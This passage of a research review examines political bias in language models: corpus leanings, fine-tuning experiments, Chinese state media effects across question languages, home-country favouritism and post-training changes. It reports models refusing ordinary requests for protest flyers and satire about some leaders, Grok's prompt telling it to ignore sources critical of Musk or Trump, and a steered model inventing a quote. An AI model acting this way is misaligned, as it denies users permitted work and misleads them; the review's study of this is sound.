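| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 |
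| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 |

The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting guides and worked out each model's stance on the same eight issues. The models generally supported the first four policies and opposed free markets, spending cuts and limits on migration. Most had no strong stance on law and order.

Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the correlation between the model's stances and the dataset's averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.92 between OLMo 3's base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 between OLMo 3's first post-trained version and the example answers, and 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, and Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the many invalid answers Pythia gave.

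### How much the correlation proves

Each correlation is based on only eight points, so even high values are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues also makes a high correlation likely. Supporting any of the first four policies in the table counts as left-wing, and supporting any of the last four as right-wing. A model that took the left-wing side on every issue with equal force, scoring 1 on the first four and −1 on the others, would have a correlation of 0.90 with the Pile, even though its answers would not reflect the Pile's finer pattern, such as the nearly even split on migration. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows little more than that the text and the models both lean left on most of these issues.

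The seven pairings are not independent either, since five involve versions of OLMo 3. The pretraining corpora also correlate closely with one another, at 0.96 on average and 0.997 for RefinedWeb and the Pile. Falcon 2's answers would therefore match the Pile about as well as they match RefinedWeb, its own corpus, so the design can't show which corpus shaped which model. Ceron and colleagues treat the similarity as a finding in itself. It suggests that developers who filter the web differently end up with text that has much the same political leaning, which would help explain why models from different companies lean similarly.

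Differences between the corpora would be a better test, but the study has few. Pythia was the only model with a slight tendency to support restrictions on migration, the issue on which its corpus, the Pile, is most evenly divided. That balance may explain the tendency, but Falcon 2 had none, although its corpus, RefinedWeb, is almost as evenly divided on migration, with 234 documents in favour of restrictions and 280 against.

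The measurements of both the documents and the models' answers have weaknesses. Language models judged the documents, and if they have political leanings, they may read ambiguous text in a way that resembles other models' answers. The team checked the stance classifier against human labels on 200 documents per issue, and its precision averaged 0.77, so roughly a quarter of the labels it assigned were wrong. As for the models' answers, *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that forcing models to choose between set answers may explain the left-wing lean in many earlier studies.

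Ceron and colleagues found that the correlations for OLMo 3 and Falcon 2 changed little when they left out one issue at a time, so no single issue produces the result. Law and order generally had the weakest stance in both the training text and the models' answers, as one would expect if the text shaped the answers.

They also checked the imbalance without using a language model to judge each document's leaning. Human annotators had rated articles from 94 American news outlets, and the team classed an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles leaned left than right. They then counted the documents in each corpus that came from these outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9 per cent of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 84.6 per cent in Dolma 3 and 79.9 per cent in Dolmino 3. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79 per cent) were classed as left-leaning, so equal numbers of documents from every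 outlet would have given nearly the same result. The check confirms that the news in these corpora comes mostly from outlets that American raters placed on the left, but not that the corpora favour such outlets over others. It also doesn't cover the much larger volume of text from other sites.

The researchers call their correlations "associative rather than causal" and say that changing the data would not necessarily change a model's stances in proportion.

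### Supreme Court cases and C4

A general lean to the left would not explain agreement on finer details as easily. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared models, corpora and the American public on 32 Supreme Court cases, such as whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. The researchers asked eight models about each case 30 times and recorded how often each model sided with the court. To measure the stance of five corpora, they searched for keywords and had a Llama model rate the documents from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly in favour). For a case about lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma.

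Answers from two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus the models were trained on. These figures are lower than those in Ceron and colleagues' study, but they are better evidence in one respect, because they are harder to explain by a shared lean to the left. OLMo's answers did not correlate significantly with those of Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole, and they correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma than with any of these groups. If a shared lean were the only reason for the match, OLMo's answers should also have resembled those of Democrats.

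The results still don't isolate the influence of a particular corpus. Most of the other models also correlated significantly with Dolma, including models with undisclosed training text. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the corpora lean in similar ways. They suspect that BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not match the corpora because text in other languages gave it a different mix of views. Llama's ratings may also have made the match look closer than it is. In a check on 80 documents, their rank correlation with human ratings was 0.68.

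*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 contentious topics in C4, using language models playing a range of personas to annotate the text. The text leaned strongly left on social topics such as gender equality and abortion but was relatively balanced on economic ones. Ceron and colleagues, however, found that documents opposing free-market policies outnumber those supporting them in every dataset, by nearly three to one in the Pile. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, either of which could explain the disagreement. The left-wing lean of web text is therefore better established on social questions than on economic ones.

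### Changing the text

Researchers can better test whether training text causes a model's political stances by training copies of one model on different text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further pretrained separate copies of each model on six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from Reddit, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing news. They then tested the models with the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian).

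The models' scores generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text. The largest reported change was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller, and adding more partisan text or repeating it more often did not make RoBERTa's scores extreme. Reddit text moved its social score by an average of 1.60 points and news by 0.64, but news had more effect on its economic score. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because social media users argue more about culture and newspapers report more on the economy.

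The extra training also affected what the models treated as false. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, each on the same labelled examples. The left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and The New York Times, while the right-leaning versions did the opposite.

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026). They trained copies of two Qwen3 models on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 political articles. Grokipedia is the encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, and its framing often differs from Wikipedia's. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of a politician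 who signed a ban on abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". On average, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans are further right than Wikipedia's, but those of Democrats are not.

Elbouanani and colleagues then had simulated users with different politics argue with each model for five turns, and recorded how often it accepted their arguments. After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted left-wing users' arguments more often than right-wing users', by 13.1 percentage points. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted right-wing users' arguments more often, by 1.2 points. In the larger model, an 8.6-point gap in favour of left-wing users almost disappeared.

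This is the best evidence here that political text can cause a lean, because the models and conversations were otherwise the same. But the experiment measures which users a model agrees with, which isn't quite the same as its own stance. The encyclopedias may also differ in length and style. Since the extra training came after the models had learned from everything else, the experiment shows that such text can change a lean, but not that similar text created the original one. *How state-controlled media and the language of a question change answers* is the subject of separate research, including a causal experiment with scripted news.

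### Why political text online leans left

Part of the explanation is who publishes political text. In the first version of their study, Ceron and colleagues traced political documents in OLMo's pretraining text to their source sites. Blogs were the largest source, and they supplied a larger share of the right-leaning documents than of the left-leaning ones. The Guardian and HuffPost were the main sources of left-leaning documents. Among the 25 largest sources, established news outlets supplied 11 per cent of left-leaning documents in Dolma and 7 per cent of right-leaning ones. In the more heavily filtered Dolmino, they supplied 14 per cent of left-leaning documents and 1 per cent of right-leaning ones, and the right-leaning text came almost entirely from blogs.

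Quality filters that prefer newspaper prose may therefore favour the left indirectly. But filtering can't be the whole explanation, because left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.3 to one in RefinedWeb, which is less heavily curated. Feng and colleagues suspect that the age of the text also matters. They found BERT and related models more socially conservative than the GPT models, possibly because the BERT family learned more from books, which tend to be older and less liberal than the modern web.

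Crawler bans don't seem to favour the left or the right. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 7.3 per cent of strongly left-wing sites and 7.0 per cent of strongly right-wing ones block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 18.5 per cent of sites that Democrats and Republicans share in similar proportions. If anything, the bans make partisan text from both sides a larger part of what remains.

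The two sides also write about different things. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning text about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and more right-leaning text about taxation, Christianity and gun laws. In FineWeb, word pairs typical of strongly left-wing sites include "climate change" and "human rights", while those typical of strongly right-wing sites include "President Trump" and "Fox News". This can skew a corpus on a particular issue even if the two sides write equal amounts overall. For example, people who worry about the climate may write about it more than people who don't.

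Some text that counts as left-wing may also just be accurate. A page that explains how carbon emissions warm the planet might look like support for environmental protection, although its main claim is scientific. Ceron and colleagues leave the relation between political stance and factual accuracy to future work. Until someone separates the two, a two-to-one ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents can't show how much of the imbalance is opinion.

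The ratio also depends on an American definition of "left". *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) notes that its datasets come from the United States, so "left" in them mostly means liberal or Democratic. Ceron and colleagues' prompt likewise equates left with "Democratic/progressive" views and right with "Republican/conservative" ones, although their policy statements come from Europe. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) instead compares models with each country's real parties, by asking the models how they would vote on motions that national parliaments have already decided. The models cast left-leaning or centrist votes and showed a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties. The lean in the models' answers is therefore less likely to be only a product of American labels, but nobody has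 yet classified the training text itself by the politics of several countries.

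## How state-controlled media and the language of a question change answers

Partisan text on the web has so many authors that researchers can rarely trace a model's stance to any of them. News scripted by a government is easier to trace because many outlets print the same wording. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces Chinese state media from a public training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. The paper, published in *Nature* in May, combines six studies. Only one is a controlled experiment on training text, so the argument depends on how well the others fit with it.

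### Why a question draws on text in its own language

The tokens in a Chinese question appeared mostly in Chinese documents during pretraining, so the question makes continuations typical of those documents more probable. Suppose foreign historians have discussed both death tolls at Sandrel in English, while almost everything in the national language repeats the official schoolbook. Asking in the national language would then make the schoolbook's figure of 31 more probable than asking in English would.

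Models also carry knowledge from one language to another. Waight and colleagues cite evidence that models trained mostly on English use it internally as an intermediate language. But they cite other research showing that some of a model's internal numbers matter mainly for certain groups of languages, and that its factual answers agree more between languages that share more vocabulary. Chinese and English have few tokens in common, so Chinese text should affect answers in Chinese more than answers in English. This difference gives researchers a way to look for the influence of Chinese media in commercial models whose training text they can't see.

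### Scripted news in a public corpus

State-coordinated media is news text that a government has scripted or selected. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl.

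Their measure compares runs of five consecutive words. If two documents each contain 500 different runs and have 100 of them in common, their similarity is 100/500, or 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

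About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched state-coordinated articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent depending on the keyword, while for football and the weather it was close to the average. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of them in the data. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the state-coordinated articles, so the share of text that was copied is probably below 1.64 per cent.

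Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in a typical corpus than Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison includes copies of state text on any site, but only Wikipedia articles on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12, which is still large.

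Scripted news is also unusually consistent, and Krestnikov's small models failed to filter out falsehoods that were consistent. Censorship makes this worse by removing text that might contradict the script.

### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

Waight and colleagues next tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had memorised state-coordinated text. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases highly characteristic of that text, and about as many characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a continuation as memorised if turning it into the real ending took fewer than about four single-character edits per ten characters.

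Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state-coordinated phrases, and completed ordinary phrases no more often. The researchers estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the models had very probably trained on this wording rather than guessed it. The test doesn't show how much of it their training data contained or where it came from, since a foreign newspaper may have quoted the same phrase. It also doesn't show that the models adopted the views expressed.

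In *Memorization Evidence*, the project's website reports higher memorization rates for newer models, but the method has changed. The researchers let the newer models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and told them to continue the text without comment. They also now accept a match anywhere in the output, which gives longer outputs more chances to match. The increase may still be real, but its size is uncertain.

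### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media that matched the scripted ones in topic, year and length, and a third on other Chinese web text. They then gave all the copies the same post-training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had skipped the extra pretraining.

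After training on 6,400 scripted articles, one copy of the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time when questioned in Chinese. The other two copies, trained on unscripted news and web text, also became more favourable, but less so. Once each copy had trained on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on web text and the version without extra pretraining both said it was. The copy trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country and used the Communist Party term "people's democracy".

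The copies differed only in the text added to their pretraining, so that text must have caused the differences in their answers. The comparison with unscripted news shows that scripting had an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news about the same subjects. But ordinary Chinese web text moved the answers in the same direction, so scripts probably don't account for the whole difference between languages in commercial models.

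The size of the effect may not carry over to those models either. The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. Documents seen later in training influence a model more, and here the Chinese documents came last in pretraining. Llama 2's training data also included little other Chinese text to offset them.

The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, but they affected answers in other languages too. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, the same order as how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also changed, but less. If commercial models have trained on similar text, they should therefore favour the Chinese government more when questions are in Chinese.

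### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues tested this prediction by putting 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language. Nine research assistants then picked the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been in. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so asking in Chinese didn't simply make every answer more positive.

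In a larger test judged by language models, the Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 72.6 per cent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, so greater capability does not appear to have removed the difference.

The researchers then repeated the test with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The team also examined what Chinese-speaking users ask ChatGPT about politics. Thirty per cent of these requests were for information or an opinion, and half were for text such as school essays and work documents, so a slant in the answers can reach people who never used the chatbot.

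The language of the question clearly causes the difference, because the researchers changed nothing else. The link to state media remains correlational. Ordinary patriotic writing could have a similar effect, and developers may post-train their models differently in Chinese. A model may also adapt its answer because a question in Chinese suggests that the user lives in China. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which is hard to explain by national pride alone. Official coverage of friendly governments might explain that better.

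NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found a similar difference on factual questions when it tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. The chatbots were more likely to give false claims when asked in Mandarin than in English. NewsGuard attributes this to the sources available in each language. For chatbots that search the web, the cause could be the pages they retrieve rather than their training.

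### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media explains the Chinese results, other countries with controlled media should show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their official language, so that no other country's media would dominate the text in that language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the official language, and had language models judge which answer was more favourable to the country. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

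The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were more critical. This is a correlation, and the countries also differ in wealth, public opinion and how much text they put online. Some of the difference may also come from the English answers. English-language journalists write critically about authoritarian governments, so an answer in Turkmen could seem favourable only because the English one is harsh.

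Two checks make these explanations less likely. The models' answers about the United States and China in the same languages did not follow the pattern, so the models weren't simply more positive about governments in those languages. The results also stayed much the same when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Neither check rules out a difference in public opinion about a country's own government. Any real effect of media control might come from a lack of critical reporting, since the researchers traced scripted articles only in China.

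Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state media control best explains the results as a group. That seems right for the direction of the effect in China. The argument is weaker for the other 37 countries, where nobody has traced state media text or trained a model on it. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models. A government that controls its press to influence its own citizens could influence models by accident, although others may now plant text on purpose.

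The same process can also spread harmless information. In a smaller test on vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities influence models too. The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats its wording closely and writes in a language with little other text.

### What happened with newer models

The models in the Nature paper were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, another page on the project's website, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. The new version also fixes a weakness in the original, which used a GPT model to judge the GPT answers and a Claude model to judge the Claude answers.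 A panel of six models from different companies now judges most comparisons.

The researchers now also exclude any question that a model refused in either language, which removes 22.5 per cent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original tests, they sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and the refusals typically lost. Excluding these questions makes the comparison of answers cleaner, but it hides any slant in what the models refuse to discuss.

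A model can be strongly biased even when its answers differ little between languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59 per cent of comparisons about China, because its English answers were already very favourable. In English, it described the country's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". To detect this kind of bias, *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language and calculates the odds that a model's answer will be judged more favourable than an average one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about China, these odds were about 40 to 1, which means its answer would be judged more favourable about 98 per cent of the time.

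*Cross-National Audit* found that the pattern across countries also persisted in newer models, which gave more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Refusals affect this result more for some models than for others, because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 per cent.

### Whether models favour their home countries

DeepSeek's answers suggest that a developer's country matters as well as the language of the question. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, an audit published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Grok, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

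The four models gave mostly similar ratings. All rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky positively and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping positively overall, but it rated Macron higher and scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelensky very positively, although Elon Musk had criticised him.

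Whether DeepSeek favours China depends on the comparison. It rated Xi higher than the other models did, but not higher than it rated Western leaders. Its ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese, especially in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than the American model GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, and also found differences between models and between languages.

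Favouritism can affect what a model treats as true. Chang and colleagues found that GPT and DeepSeek agreed more with false claims glorifying a leader when they were more favourable to that leader. Favourability had a less consistent effect on how the models responded to false attacks, which they often rejected or refused to discuss. Models may therefore accept false praise of a leader more readily than false attacks.

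More recent reports say Chinese models are promoting Beijing's views more actively. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports a NewsGuard audit in which five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 60 per cent of the time. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), early criticism of DeepSeek focused on its refusal to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but there is now more evidence of answers that subtly favour China.

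### Creators' ideology and American values

Two studies seem to conflict on how much a model's country of origin matters. Buyl and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked models from several regions to describe politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in the descriptions differed between models from different regions, and also between languages for the same model. But *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found American values in Chinese models too.

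The second study, *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, used a 36-statement questionnaire about moral intuitions, such as loyalty and respect for authority, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. It scored the similarity between a model's ratings and a person's from −1 to 1, after removing any general tendency to give high or low ratings. On the 19 questions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller in Chinese models than in American ones. Asking the questions in the respondents' language raised similarity by about 0.04, as did telling the model that it had their nationality.

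The result from the moral questionnaire is harder to interpret because the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model could therefore match Americans better without having learned distinctively American values. However, the researchers found that the models tilted towards Americans much more than the Chinese average did. The 19 survey questions don't have this problem, but five models refused to answer some of them and were left out of the main analysis.

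The studies are compatible because they cover different topics. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* left out most of the World Values Survey, partly because Chinese respondents had not answered some of its questions about political regimes. It therefore covers attitudes to divorce but not to the Communist Party. Buyl and colleagues studied judgements of political figures, which matter much more to governments. A Chinese model could easily have learned its answers about divorce from the same mostly English web text as American models, and its answers about Xi from Chinese news or post-training. The Chinese government requires models to embed "socialist values", which gives developers a reason to change political answers in particular.

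This would also explain why language had a large effect in Waight and colleagues' tests but a small one here, since Chinese state media write constantly about Xi and the Party and presumably much less about euthanasia. The word "creators" in Buyl and colleagues' title still needs some caution, because a company chooses both the corpus and the post-training, and comparing finished models can't separate their effects.

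### Refusals to criticise autocrats

The Oversight Board's report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) seemed to show that American models protect authoritarian governments even when the questions are in English. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

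The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive group and 14 per cent of those about the permissive group. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. The size of the difference is uncertain because the sample had only ten places. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio for refusal runs from 2.8 to 27.

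Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) fairly describes the average result in its headline, but the board sorted places by their speech laws, not by whether they were western, and three of the five permissive places are outside Europe and North America. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, presents the report alongside the Nature paper as evidence that Chinese censorship may affect American models. The two findings probably have different causes, because the board asked all its questions in English, and Waight and colleagues found that answers about China were less favourable in English.

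A free press could produce part of the difference without any censorship. Journalists and comedians in free countries publish a lot of criticism of their own leaders, and a model that has read thousands of jokes about Trump but few about the King of Cambodia may write jokes about Trump more readily. This explanation is less convincing for Xi or the Saudi crown prince, whom English-language newspapers often criticize.

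Taiwan has a free press, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 per cent for the other permissive places. The board's breakdown also lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing a quarter of requests about Taiwan, although its text says that this model refused none. Several model names appear to be in the wrong rows. If the names are put in alphabetical order, the figures match the totals in the text, and the model that refused a quarter would be DeepSeek-V3.

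Differences between models also suggest that the press is not the only cause. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about either permissive or restrictive places. GPT-5.2 refused 23 per cent of requests about permissive places and 24 per cent about restrictive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none about permissive places and 30 per cent about restrictive ones. The developers of all three models draw heavily on public web text, so a free press should have affected the models similarly.

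The models' opinions fit the explanation even less well. When the models agreed to answer, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments than restrictive ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a critical press made models more hostile to democratic leaders. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion on supporting a restrictive government, it advised against it and nearly always mentioned human rights. DeepSeek-V3 was the clearest exception, with answers favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 cases.

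Caution about danger and the law probably explains more of the refusals. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and flyers are riskier to hand out. The models were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive. Their reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57 per cent of these answers, compared with 12 per cent of similar answers about permissive governments. The board warns that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour. It suggests that associations in the training text may explain some of the differences, but that post-training more likely caused the most consistent ones.

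## How later training changes stances and what counts as neutral

A base model tends to continue a political sentence in whatever voice the sentence suggests. The political scientist Wendy Tam gives examples from Llama 3.1 8B in *The Neutral Mask*. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base version writes as if it were that conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and limited government. Given "The ACLU fights for", it writes on behalf of the civil liberties group and uses "we". The post-trained version describes both organisations from the outside and lists their positions. Whether that is neutral depends on the definition, and developers and the US government have adopted different ones.

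### How post-training changes what an assistant asserts

If the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning summarise both sides of the abortion debate, the model will probably do the same for gun control, even if no example mentions guns. It can pick up a slant in the same way. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents far outnumber right-leaning ones in OLMo 3's example answers.

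Many developers also train a reward model, which scores answers. It usually learns from pairs in which a person has marked one answer as better. If *r* is the score, training minimises

−log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose the reward model scores the answer a person preferred at 1.2 and the other answer at 0.2. It then gives the person's choice a probability of σ(1.2 − 0.2), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well. Any trait the preferred answers share can raise the score, including a political leaning that raters weren't asked to judge.

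Some developers write down the traits they want a model to have. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which rewards answers that match a list of such traits. They include answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints.

A system prompt changes answers without changing the model itself. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models short descriptions of a role. "You are a philosopher" did not affect their ratings of the world as good or safe. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for others raised their ratings of the world as safe and alive, and changed their answers on more than half of the positions in a wider survey of worldviews. Anthropic asks Claude for balance in its system prompt, and reports that this makes a substantial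 difference but is not foolproof.

### The partisan direction inside Llama

Tam's two studies examine how post-training affects a model's internal representation of politics. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam recorded the activations of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. She trained a linear probe on these activations to distinguish Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. At the 18th of the model's 32 layers, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94 per cent of the time. When she asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no partisan content, but the gap suggests that the model represents more about partisanship than its answers show.

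The probe's weights define a direction in the model's activations. Tam pushed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. When she pushed left, it wrote that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be "more equitable and effective". When she pushed right, it called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman, though she found no record of him saying it. For a sentence about the minimum wage, the model cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute in one case and one by the libertarian Cato Institute in the other.

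The direction therefore affects what the model writes, but not always as expected. When Tam pushed the model right on a sentence about adding judges to the Supreme Court, it defended the idea as constitutional. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text either. Without it, the model described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care".

*The Neutral Mask* compares this model with its base version on 84 unfinished sentences. Along the same direction, the base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the post-trained model's from −0.01 to 0.39. The base model's completions described Medicare for All as "a disaster for the American people" and access to abortion as "a right, not a privilege", while the post-trained model gave a balanced or descriptive answer to every political prompt.

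To investigate the change, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of simpler components. She identified five that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. On these prompts, they were sometimes active in the base model but never in the post-trained one. She then artificially added some of them. The base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke" when she added the anti-Biden component and a moral imperative when she added the progressive one. The post-trained model described the programmes neutrally in both cases.

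Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the text the model writes. "Cuts" seems too strong, since in her other study, pushing along the whole partisan direction changed the same post-trained model's text. The connection is at least much weaker for the individual components she tested.

The narrower range of scores may also partly reflect an assistant's writing style rather than political moderation. Tam cautions that she trained the probe on the post-trained model, so its scores for the base model can't be read as left or right. The post-trained model's activations had become more uniform in general, using 244 different components across all the prompts, compared with 706 for the base model. On 83 of the 84 prompts, the component that contributed most to the post-trained model's score represented a formal style with numbered points.

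Tam studied only one small model. Her suggestion that forced-choice questions explain the left-wing lean in other studies is hard to reconcile with *IssueBench*, which found that models, including a larger Llama 3.1, wrote one-sided essays and other texts. Her results make it plausible that a model could become less balanced if it inferred a user's politics from a long conversation, though neither experiment tested this.

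Post-training can also shift a model's outlook in ways unrelated to political parties. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B gave a bleaker view of the world than the base version. The two versions rated how enticing the world is similarly, so post-training did not simply lower every score. Eight assistants from six companies also averaged below the human mean on all four of the questionnaire's scales. The before-and-after comparison covers only one model and can't show which part of Meta's post-training caused the change. The change was presumably unintended, which suggests that a developer can alter a model's view of the world while training it for something else.

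### Grok and direct intervention

A developer's instructions changed the Grok chatbot's answers on particular subjects within hours. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. After Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in May, xAI blamed another unauthorised change and began publishing its prompts.

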